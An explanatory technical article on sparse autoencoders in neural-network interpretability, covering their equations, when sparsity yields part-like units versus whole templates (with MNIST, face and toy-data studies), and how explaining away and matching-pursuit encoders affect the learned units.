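# Interpretability of sparse autoencoder features and how to measure whether units are part-based

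## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what are parts and prototypes?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each input from a few active hidden units. Its hidden layer may be far wider than the input, but the limit on active units forces it to express each input as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, use SAEs to split the internal state of a language or vision model into pieces that a person can inspect one at a time. They hope that each unit will stand for something a person can name. They often also hope that the units will combine as parts do, with the same unit appearing in many different wholes, but a unit can have either property without the other.

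### Encoder, decoder and loss

Take an input x, a list of n numbers. For an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, x holds the brightness of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The encoder turns x into a list z of m activations, one for each unit:

z = σ(E(x − b) + a)

Here E is a matrix with one row per unit, a and b are lists of learned offsets (biases), and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Row i of E is the encoder vector of unit i. Its dot product with the input measures how well the two match, and the unit becomes active when the match is good enough. The decoder then produces the reconstruction, x̂:

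x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that unit i adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation zᵢ. (Older work calls these vectors atoms, and the whole set a dictionary.) So every unit has one vector for detecting a feature and another for reconstructing the input, and the equations don't require the two to match. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same matrix for both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that defines it. Most later designs learn the two separately.

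Training adjusts E, a, b and the decoder vectors to make a loss small, on average, over a large set of inputs:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much error is traded for a sparser code. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, with a fixed number of units, sparser codes usually give less accurate reconstructions.

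Most current SAEs enforce sparsity in one of these ways:

- **L1 penalty.** σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the sum of all the activations.
- **TopK.** σ keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no penalty term.
- **JumpReLU.** Each unit has a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and S(z) simply counts the active units.

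The L1 penalty, the oldest of these, penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks activations that ought to be large. A network could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. To prevent this, papers such as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) hold every decoder vector to length one. TopK avoids both problems, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it to train an SAE with 16 million units on the activations of GPT-4.

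The choice of activation function also affects which concepts an SAE can find. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the region of input space where a unit of each design can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK it is a wedge, because a unit is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. If a concept's examples fill a region with a different shape, longer training will not give that concept a clean unit of its own.

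### Where the idea comes from

The equations come from a theory of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place and angle, and in 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparsity alone could account for this. They modelled each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which is another name for decoder vectors, and minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many of them. They trained 192 functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural scenes. Nearly all the functions became short, oriented edges, each confined to one spot in the patch. Principal components analysis, the standard way to summarise such data, instead gives patterns that cover the whole patch.

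For each image, Olshausen and Field searched for the best set of weights. Overlapping functions compete in that search through explaining away, in which once one function accounts for an edge, the edge no longer counts in favour of the others. An SAE replaces the search with a one-pass encoder, which uses a single step of matrix multiplication to approximate the result with much less computation. Bricken and colleagues preferred the encoder because it can handle billions of training examples, and because they worried that an iterative search might be powerful enough to find features that the network under study could not use.

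Researchers wanted to apply this to neural networks because individual neurons were often hard to interpret. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, as directions at right angles. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, as overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks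 like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a ReLU can filter out faint noise.

If real networks do this, examining neurons one by one will not reveal the features, but an SAE with more units than the layer has neurons might separate the directions. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a layer of 512 neurons, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. The approach rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly, because the SAE is trained only on activations and never on the true features, meaning the properties that generate the data or that the network really uses. Any match between a unit and a true feature has to be inferred afterwards.

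### Pixels and activations

Olshausen and Field could display each basis function as an image because each of its 256 numbers corresponds to one pixel of the patch. The decoder vectors of an SAE trained on MNIST also have one entry per pixel, so the 784 entries of each vector form a 28 × 28 image. One can look at the image to see whether it shows a pen stroke or an entire digit.

When an SAE is trained on a learned representation, meaning the internal activations of another network, its decoder vectors can't be viewed as images. Each is a list of 512 or several thousand numbers with no spatial layout, and the individual coordinates often have no meaning either. Elhage and colleagues argue this for word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If any invertible linear map is applied to the embeddings and undone in the next weights, the coordinates change but the model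 behaves exactly as before. Even when the SAE's input comes from a network that processes photographs, its decoder vectors are still directions in that network's activation space.

So people interpret these units indirectly, through the inputs that activate them and the effects of removing them. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues describe a unit in a small language model that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they subtracted its contribution, it mainly made a following "s" less likely, as one would expect if the model uses the unit for possessives and words like "let's".

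Nobody can do that by hand for thousands of units, so Cunningham and colleagues also used an automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages on which a unit is active, writes a description of the unit, and uses that description to predict the unit's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five units in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 (for "actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (for the number 5, along with some names and nouns). On average, their units scored higher than neurons and several other kinds of direction, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one.

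### Parts and prototypes

An SAE might reconstruct a handwritten 7 by adding the decoder vectors of two units, one a horizontal bar and the other a slanted downstroke. The same bar can form the top of a 5, and the same downstroke can serve as a 1. These units are part-like because each represents one component, recurs across different digits, and combines with other active units to form the reconstruction.

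The SAE might instead have a unit whose decoder vector is a typical 7. That unit accounts for most of the image, and other units make small corrections at most. Such a unit is prototype-like and is of little use for drawing a 5.

Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, found both parts and prototypes in a network with 400 hidden units trained to reconstruct and classify MNIST digits. Many were "part-units", whose decoder vectors look like pen strokes, and a smaller number were "categorical-units", whose decoder vectors look like whole digits. The strokes adjusted a prototype to match the particular digit in the image. Rolfe and LeCun describe the two types as ends of a continuum, and they set the cut-offs between the groups by rule of thumb.

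Plain SAEs with no classification task can learn either parts or prototypes. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several current designs on MNIST with 1,000 units and about ten active per image. The TopK and JumpReLU versions learned what look like pen strokes, while the ReLU version learned what look like full digits. This is a judgement by eye on the 25 most frequently active units of each SAE, but visual inspection is a fair method for pixel data.

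Both outcomes are unsurprising because the loss has no term for parts or wholes. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited units, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering decoder vectors densely through the space. It would have the lowest possible loss, but its dictionary would be an enormous collection of templates with no structure to learn from.

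### Interpretable and part-like are separate properties

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature interpretable when its values track the presence or absence of a single concept that can be described in ordinary language. This definition applies to each unit alone, whereas being part-like depends on how a unit behaves among others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) gives the example that if units combine like parts, the ones active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", with some units for yellow added. In synthetic data built from known directions, wide enough SAEs came close to this. In a real language model, the set of active SAE units changed in ways that did not match the change in meaning, even though earlier work had found many individual units of such SAEs quite readable.

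All four combinations of the two properties occur, at least roughly.

A pen-stroke unit on MNIST is both interpretable and part-like. Anyone can see what it is, and it helps to draw several digits.

A unit that represents a whole digit, such as "a 7", is easy to interpret but is not part-like. Language models provide subtler cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first one to see whether those vectors were sums of simpler pieces. A unit for "Einstein" decomposed into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They use coloured shapes to explain why an SAE has an incentive to learn such combinations. Six units are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine units, one for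 each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The "blue square" unit is easy to name, but it combines two parts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) treats such blends as a defect and adds a training penalty on any decoder vector that a second SAE can easily rebuild.

"Einstein" is harder to classify than the 7. It is a whole compared with "scientist" and "Germany", but it could count as a part in a sentence about Einstein's violin. The whole is clear in an image of a digit, but in a language model's activations someone has to decide what the whole is, and that decision can affect whether a unit counts as a part or a whole.

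Some units behave like parts but are hard to name. In the ReLU and JumpReLU versions that Costa and colleagues trained, the most frequently active unit has a decoder vector close to −b, the negative of the bias. It recurs across digits in combination with other units and subtracts some of the baseline, but it doesn't correspond to a stroke. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies similar units in the language model Gemma 2 2B, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and therefore alongside many different units. One group of them reads directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next, and the passages that activate these units show no clear pattern. But removing some of those directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, so some of these units have a function that can be found by intervening on the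 model, even though it isn't apparent from activating examples. It is less certain whether each unit counts as one component, since they tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions.

The clearest example of a unit with neither property is a neuron in an ordinary network, not a unit of an SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out both superposition and combination, yet neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simplified case with a single on/off neuron shows why. There are four equally likely features, A to D, exactly one of which is present, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts A perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always guesses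 between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. SAEs train on squared error instead of this prediction loss, which Bricken and colleagues expect to weaken the incentive to mix features, but the example is still a reason not to infer much from the mere fact that few units are active.

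## When does sparsity produce parts, and when does it produce whole templates?

The best-known evidence that a learning algorithm can find parts comes from Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, who applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to photographs of faces in 1999. NMF writes each image as a weighted sum of basis images, much as an SAE adds up decoder vectors, but it has no encoder or sparsity penalty. It requires only that the activations and the pixels of the basis images be non-negative. Lee and Seung obtained basis images that looked like mouths, noses and eyes. Two older methods, principal components analysis and vector quantisation (which represents each image by a single template), gave whole faces.

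Lee and Seung argued that parts combine by addition, so an algorithm that cannot subtract should tend to find them. If one basis image contains a whole face, no other basis image can remove a nose that doesn't match. But a whole face has no negative pixels either, so the constraint permits templates as well as parts. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, reran NMF on two collections of faces. CBCL, which Lee and Seung had used, gave parts again, but ORL gave basis images that covered the whole face. Earlier researchers had seen the same failure and attributed it mainly to the ORL faces being less carefully aligned, since a basis image of a mouth is of little use when the mouth's position varies between images.

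### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Hoyer then extended NMF so that he could fix the sparseness of each basis image, which is weight sparsity, or of each unit's activations over the whole collection. His sparseness measure runs from 0, when all the numbers in a list are equal, to 1, when only one is non-zero.

| Images | Constraint | Basis images learned |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL faces | None | Parts |
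| CBCL faces | Basis images at 0.8 | Parts |
| CBCL faces | Activations at 0.8 | Whole faces, as in vector quantisation |
| CBCL faces | Basis images at 0.2 | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | None | Whole faces |
| ORL faces | Basis images raised from 0.5 to 0.75 | A change from whole faces to parts |
| Natural scenes | None | Round blobs |
| Natural scenes | Activations at 0.85 | Short, oriented edges |

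On faces, sparsity in the basis images favors parts, while sparsity in the activations favors whole templates. A basis image with few non-zero pixels can cover only a small region, so several must combine to make a face. A unit that may be active on only a few images has to account for more of each one, and a template does that best. People often call both constraints "sparse", so it is easy to expect sparse activations to produce parts.

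The natural scenes are an exception, because sparse activations turned blobs into edges there, much as they did for Olshausen and Field. A likely reason is that small patches of scenery have no recurring whole. The same few faces or digits recur in roughly the same position, but two patches of woodland hardly ever match, so a template of one would be nearly useless for the other. If so, the effect of sparse activations depends on how many different wholes the data contain, as the arithmetic further down also suggests.

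These experiments have limited implications for a modern SAE because Hoyer restricted how often each unit is active across images, whereas an SAE usually restricts how many units are active on each input. If every unit is active on 2% of images, the average image activates 2% of the units, but that share can vary a lot from image to image.

The more serious difference concerns weight sparsity, the setting that produced parts from the ORL faces. It makes sense for pixels because a part of a face occupies a few of them. When the coordinates of a learned representation are arbitrary, a direction that is sparse in one set of coordinates can be dense in another. Even where the coordinates are meaningful, a true feature need not be sparse in them. Hoyer gives the example of a table of patients and symptoms, in which each disease is rare but may cause many symptoms, so sparse activations would suit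 the table better than sparse basis vectors.

### From strokes to digits

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this question to autoencoders. Their network, an early TopK SAE, keeps k units active per image and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They trained it on MNIST with 1,000 units at several values of k. With k = 100, the units were very local, and Makhzani and Frey considered them too primitive for a simple classifier to use. With k = 40, the units were longer pen strokes. With k = 10, the units were "too global" and no longer divided the digits into parts.

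They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the digits from the activations. Its error rate was 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10, so k = 25 worked best of the three. The error rate measures how well the units separate the ten classes. It is only indirect evidence about parts, because a dictionary of perfect digit templates would also help classify digits.

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2015) found the same progression with a different rule. For each unit, they kept only the largest few percent of its activations across a batch of images, which is closer to what Hoyer did. Keeping 10% gave very local features, 5% gave longer strokes, and 2% gave features too global to count as parts. With 1,000 units, those settings leave an average of 100, 50 and 20 units active per image. A convolutional version, whose units can appear anywhere in the image,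 also stopped splitting digits into parts when the limit was too tight.

These are older networks, and their numbers don't carry over directly. Costa and colleagues' TopK SAE also had 1,000 units and about ten active per image, yet it learned what look like strokes, so the number of active units cannot be the only factor. The course of training may also matter. Makhzani and Frey noticed that when k is small, the network starts by assigning single units to groups of similar images, as a clustering algorithm would. Those units then keep being selected, and the others stop learning. Starting at k = 100 and lowering it gradually to 15 kept all the units in use. Some templates may therefore be left over from early training, even where a dictionary of strokes would have had a lower loss.

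In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015) tried to get parts by bringing back Lee and Seung's constraint. They added a penalty on the square of each weight in the encoder and decoder, but only for negative weights. With 196 units on MNIST, their network learned strokes and dots, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder of the time learned blurred digits and pieces of digits. On the ORL faces, it learned eyes, noses and mouths, often several in one unit, while plain NMF mostly learned whole faces. Raising the penalty a hundredfold made the parts smaller.

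Hosseini-Asl and colleagues replaced the ordinary autoencoder's penalty on all large weights with the penalty on negative weights, so their comparison changes two things at once. Some of the improvement, especially in reconstruction, could come from no longer penalizing large positive weights. The result is still consistent with Hoyer's, since negative weights shrank towards zero and the weights became sparser.

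Most current SAEs require activations to be non-negative, but their decoder vectors can have negative entries, which they need to reconstruct learned representations that contain negative values. One unit can therefore cancel part of what another adds, so Lee and Seung's argument for parts, which requires both activations and decoder vectors to be non-negative, no longer applies.

### Why a composite can cost less than its parts

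When parts occur together, the sparsity penalty is lower if one unit represents the whole than if a separate unit represents each part. Suppose an input is the sum of two orthogonal parts, p and q, each of length one. A dictionary with one unit for each part reconstructs the input exactly with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. If a single template unit replaces them, its decoder vector must also have length one, so it is (p + q)/√2. This unit reconstructs the input exactly with one activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. A penalty on the number of active units would also be lower, because one unit is active instead of two. For a whole made of s such parts, the L1 penalty is sλ with part units and √s λ with a template, so the saving grows with the number of parts.

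Composites need a wider dictionary than parts do, as with Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes. If each input contains one of ten left parts and one of ten right parts, 20 part units cover every case, but composites need 100 units, one for each pair. An SAE with 20 composite units could match only a fifth of the pairs. An SAE with 1,000 units has room for all 100 composites and lowers its loss by learning them. A wide dictionary under strong sparsity therefore favours composites.

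*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this incentive as arising when two factors often occur together. In the example with left and right parts, no pair occurs more often than chance predicts, yet sparsity still favors the composites. Correlation makes composites worthwhile in smaller dictionaries, but in a wide enough dictionary they are worthwhile without it.

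There are also solutions in between. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, made a set of 256 images called Swimmer, in which a stick figure has four limbs and each limb can take four positions. Leaving out the torso, which never changes, and giving each limb length one, the options for an exact reconstruction include these:

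| What each unit represents | Units needed | Active per image | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limb in one position | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Two limbs, in two fixed pairs | 32 | 2 | 2.83 |
| The whole figure | 256 | 1 | 2 |

With four active units, each unit can represent a single limb. With two, units must combine limbs, and with one, the unit must represent the whole figure. The strokes in Makhzani and Frey's units similarly grew longer as k fell. The table also suggests why natural scenes are different. If a patch could contain any of thousands of combinations of edges, no practical dictionary could hold a template for each.

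### What pushes back towards parts

In the cases so far, the parts have always appeared together and at full strength. Real parts sometimes appear alone, and a composite then fits poorly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The new word replaces two, but the person can't use it for a tree with no sidewalk.

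When q appears alone, the composite can reconstruct it with a squared error of ½ at best. Suppose the SAE has only two units, and compare a dictionary of p and q with one of p and the composite. With λ = 0.1, p and q give the lower loss once q appears alone more than about 12% as often as the pair does. So when units are scarce, a modest number of isolated parts is enough to make p and q the better dictionary. With a third unit, the SAE can keep both parts and add the composite for inputs that contain both.

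Hoyer had shown this effect in an earlier paper, *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002). He built images of 3 × 3 pixels from ten features, which were the six single bars and the four double bars made of two neighbouring bars. With ten units and an L1 penalty, his algorithm found all ten. Plain NMF found the six single bars when it had six units, but it never found the double bars, however many units it had, because the single bars already reconstruct every image and adding double bars would not reduce its loss. Hoyer counted finding the double bars as a success for sparsity. They were true features of his data, since he had used them to generate the images. If he had generated the images from single bars alone, with some pairs occurring often, the same units would look like a mistake, but the loss does not distinguish between these two cases.

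Parts can also vary in strength. Let the input be ap + bq, with a and b drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A composite adds p and q in equal amounts, so using it alone leaves a squared error of (a − b)²/2, which averages 1/12, or an eighth of the input's average squared length. A dictionary with p, q and the composite can remove this error by using the composite for the amount that p and q share and one part unit for the remainder.

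In this case, the effect of adding the composite depends on the penalty. The three-unit dictionary still lowers L1, because representing the shared amount with the composite takes less total activation than using separate part units. But two units are active with or without the composite, so adding it doesn't lower a penalty that counts active units. Under TopK, a composite can't improve reconstruction once K is as large as the number of parts in an input, because the part units can already reconstruct the input exactly. This may help to explain why Costa and colleagues saw whole digits with ReLU, which uses an L1 penalty, and strokes with TopK and JumpReLU. Other differences between the designs could have the same effect.

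### When recovery is guaranteed

Donoho and Stodden asked when NMF must find the true parts, whatever algorithm one uses to compute it. They proved that it does under these conditions:

- **Generative model.** Every image really is a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative activations.
- **Separability.** For each position of each part, there is some pixel that only this part in this position lights up.
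- **Complete factorial sampling.** The images include every combination of the parts' positions.

The number of units in the factorisation must also equal the number of combinations of part and position, which is 16 for Swimmer. The solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the units.

Their proof is geometric. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the non-negative combinations of the basis images form a cone that must contain all the points. If every pixel is always at least slightly bright, the points lie well inside the region of non-negative values, and many different cones fit around them. The cone is unique only if some images are missing particular parts and the pixels for those parts are completely dark. These images lie on the faces of the true cone, so no other cone fits.

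Donoho and Stodden ran Lee and Seung's code on Swimmer, and it recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. Every image contains the torso, so the data don't determine which unit it belongs to.

Ordinary data routinely violate the sampling condition. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, points out that removing one of 16 combinations of shape and colour is enough to make the two statistically dependent, and that some dependencies, such as the one between facial hair and gender, are part of the world itself. The theorem's condition on the number of units is at least as big an obstacle for SAEs. A dictionary with 256 units can also fit the Swimmer data exactly by storing every figure, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

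Peng and colleagues prove a result that is closer to the SAE setting. They assume that a representation is a sum of at most K active features out of a large number M, which can exceed the number of dimensions. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K active units, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M units must sometimes use at least 2K.

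This does not contradict the example with left and right parts, in which composites used one active unit instead of two, because that example breaks the theorem's conditions. Two left parts never occur together, and every part has the same strength. Whether sparsity produces parts or whole templates in a real network therefore depends heavily on how freely the network's features combine.

The theorem also requires the directions in each competing dictionary to be distinct enough that no small group of them can cancel out. This rules out a dictionary containing p, q and their sum. Ordinary SAE training has no such requirement, so an SAE can learn all three.

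### Composed features in trained SAEs

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs learn composites, using toy data whose true features were known. The data had two groups of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each group. A tiny network compressed the four features into two dimensions, placing the members of each group in opposite directions and the two groups at right angles. They then trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on these two-dimensional activations.

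In the first version, both features in an input always had the same strength, and the SAEs mostly learned pairs. A reader objected in the comments that this data set contains only points on the two diagonals, so the pairs are the natural features, and the individual colours and shapes exist only in the experimenters' description. The lead author agreed that the SAE was not really learning composed features there.

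The second version is harder to dismiss on those grounds because the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned pairs almost every time. The geometry explains much of this result. If the strengths are a and b, units along the original axes give an L1 of a + b, which averages 1. Units along the diagonals reconstruct the data just as exactly, but their L1 is √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94. The reader noted that the diagonals are again the main directions of this data, which fills a square evenly. An SAE trained only on this data has no information about which axes the experimenters intended.

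Anders and colleagues then made three-quarters of the inputs contain a single feature. This gave the SAEs direct evidence about the original features, and more of them found those features, but no setting of the learning rate or the penalty made them do so reliably. On the earlier data, the researchers had also tried adding a penalty on similarity between decoder vectors, which did not help. The experiment may be unusually hard for SAEs because it has four features in only two dimensions. One commenter observed that many of the trained SAEs had not reached the lowest loss they could achieve, and another recalled that a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions had worked much better.

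In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used a toy model with orthogonal features, each active with its own probability, so they knew the true average number of active features. They trained SAEs with that number and with different ones, and concluded that the wrong number leads to the wrong features. Nobody knows the true number for a real language model, and people often choose the SAE's number as a compromise between reconstruction and readability.

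The newest evidence from real models suggests that having too few active units may matter more than having too many units in total. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two models that turn texts into vectors. Small SAEs had a general unit for texts that begin with "a". In medium SAEs, it broke up into units for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", whose decoder vectors each mixed the general "a" direction with a specific one. In the largest SAEs, the general unit came back alongside separate units for the specific beginnings. But the largest SAEs also had more active units per text, 128 against 32 in the smallest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active units too, the general unit no longer broke up at medium sizes.

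That is what the arithmetic predicts if the medium SAEs were merging features to stay within their limit. The evidence that the largest SAEs found true parts is weaker. Peng and colleagues described the mixtures using directions from the largest SAE as stand-ins for the true features, so that SAE's own units look pure by construction. The directions for different beginnings provide better evidence because they became almost orthogonal. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 units to 0.008 with 131,072, as expected if they no longer share a general "a" component.

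They also found that about 70% of the decoder vectors in a 4,096-unit SAE had a close match in every larger SAE. This counts against the idea that wider SAEs only split features into finer ones. But the stable units aren't necessarily parts, because a whole template that is common enough could be just as stable.

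## What does explaining away do to the units?

So far, the comparisons of parts and composites have assumed that each input gets the best possible activations for a given dictionary. Finding those activations requires explaining away, in which overlapping units compete. A one-pass encoder only approximates this competition.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies the textbook wet-lawn example of explaining away to SAEs. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each wet the grass on 30% of mornings, independently, and that nothing else does. If the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. If the roof is also wet, which only rain can cause, that probability drops back to 30%, because rain already accounts for the wet grass.

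### How the loss makes units inhibit one another

Hold the dictionary fixed and look for the activations that minimise the loss on a single input x. With an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and half the squared error (which only rescales λ), the loss is

½‖x − (z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ)‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

One way to lower it is to nudge every activation in the direction that reduces the loss, reset any negative ones to zero, and repeat. This is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. If every decoder vector has length one, the update for unit i is

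zᵢ ← max(0, zᵢ + η(dᵢ·x − zᵢ − hᵢ − λ))

where η is the step size and hᵢ is the sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ over all the other units j. The term dᵢ·x is the evidence for the unit, and hᵢ is inhibition. Every other active unit subtracts its own activation multiplied by the overlap between the two decoder vectors. Orthogonal units leave each other alone, and units that point in partly opposite directions excite each other.

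If D is the matrix with the decoder vectors as its columns, the overlaps are the entries of DᵀD, and the update for all units at once is

z ← max(0, (I − ηDᵀD)z + ηDᵀx − ηλ)

The squared error produces the inhibition without anyone having to design it, because two units that both add the same thing to the reconstruction overshoot the input.

For a worked example, describe a morning by two numbers, the wetness of the grass and the wetness of the roof. The sprinkler unit has the decoder vector (1, 0), and the rain unit has (0.6, 0.8). The input is (1, 0), which is wet grass and a dry roof. An encoder that reuses the decoder vectors gives the sprinkler a score of 1 and rain a score of 0.6, so the rain unit looks fairly active on a morning when it hasn't rained. ISTA, starting from zero with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, goes like this:

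| Step | Sprinkler unit | Rain unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0 |

Both units start to rise. As the sprinkler unit grows, it takes away more and more of the evidence for rain, and by the tenth step the rain unit is silent. In the limit, the inhibition is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which leaves rain with 0.06 of its original 0.6. That is less than λ, so becoming active would cost more than it saves. (The L1 penalty shrinks the sprinkler unit's activation from 1 to 0.9.)

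### What a single pass cannot compute

A threshold above 0.6 would also have turned off the rain unit here. But light rain, at half strength, gives the input (0.3, 0.4) and a rain score of 0.5, which is lower than the unit's score when there was no rain. Any threshold that removes the false alarm therefore also removes the light rain. ISTA gets both cases right with the same λ, and on the second input it converges to 0.4 for rain and zero for the sprinkler.

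An SAE can also learn encoder vectors that cancel interference, because they don't have to match its decoder vectors. For example, a rain unit with the encoder vector (0, 1.25) responds only to the roof and gives the right score on both mornings. This method is limited, because an encoder vector in n dimensions can be orthogonal to at most n − 1 independent directions, and an SAE usually has many more units than dimensions.

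Noise creates a problem even with two units. Vafaii and colleagues consider data in which each feature is independently on or off, and the input is the sum of the active decoder vectors plus Gaussian noise in every coordinate. The correct output for a unit is the probability that its feature is on, given the input. They prove that if a unit's decoder vector overlaps with another one but isn't parallel to it, no encoder of the form f(w·x + b), with weights w, bias b and any function f, can give this probability for every input.

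The reason is easiest to see with two features whose decoder vectors have length one, and noise of variance one. If we knew that feature 2 was off, the log-odds of feature 1 would be d₁·x plus a constant. If we knew that it was on, they would be lower by d₁·d₂, the same overlap that appears in ISTA. Since we don't know which is true, the right amount to subtract is between 0 and d₁·d₂, and it depends on how likely feature 2 is to be on, which depends on d₂·x. The log-odds of feature 1 therefore depend on two projections of the input, whose relative importance changes from one input to the next. An encoder of the form f(w·x + b) uses only one projection, so it gives the same output for all inputs that share it.

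The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs but not TopK SAEs, in which a unit's activity depends on all the other scores. However, TopK just keeps the units with the K highest scores, regardless of how much they overlap. With K = 2 and the same weights for encoding and decoding, a TopK encoder would keep both the sprinkler and the phantom rain.

The proposition concerns exact probabilities, so it leaves open how large the error is in practice. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt had already proved a related result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that an SAE's encoder cannot infer sparse activations accurately even in cases where a better algorithm could. This shortfall is usually called the amortisation gap, the difference between the activations from the one-pass encoder and the optimal activations for the same input and dictionary. On the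 sprinkler morning, an encoder that reuses the decoder vectors and subtracts λ gives (0.9, 0.5), while the optimum is (0.9, 0), so the gap is the 0.5 activation for rain.

Rough numbers show why this could matter in a large model. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions a network needs to store a million concepts when 100 are active at once. A non-linear search can recover the active concepts from about 920 dimensions, whereas reading each one off with a linear function takes about 20,000. A typical model has a few thousand dimensions, well above the first number and well below the second, although the paper's estimates leave out constant factors and an SAE's encoder is not purely linear.

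### Matching pursuit

The amortisation gap matters only if closing it changes the units, so several groups have built SAEs with real competition between units in the encoder. The simplest design uses matching pursuit. The encoder picks the unit whose decoder vector best matches the input, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. In the wet-grass example, it picks the sprinkler unit first, which leaves nothing to explain, so the rain unit stays inactive.

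However, matching pursuit is greedy. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that it sets each activation once and doesn't correct it. If the sprinkler runs at strength 1 and it also rains at strength 0.5, the input is (1.3, 0.4). Matching pursuit attributes all 1.3 of the wet grass to the sprinkler, which leaves rain with an activation of only 0.32. ISTA adjusts both activations together, and with a small λ would bring them close to the true values of 1 and 0.5.

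A one-pass encoder is guaranteed to find the right units only if the decoder vectors hardly overlap, so SAEs with one-pass encoders tend to learn nearly orthogonal vectors. Partly for this reason, Costa and colleagues proposed the matching-pursuit SAE in 2025. On MNIST, it learned a dictionary with more overlap than the other SAEs did, but the units it selected for any one image overlapped less. Its dictionary can contain similar units because they compete and are rarely selected for the same image.

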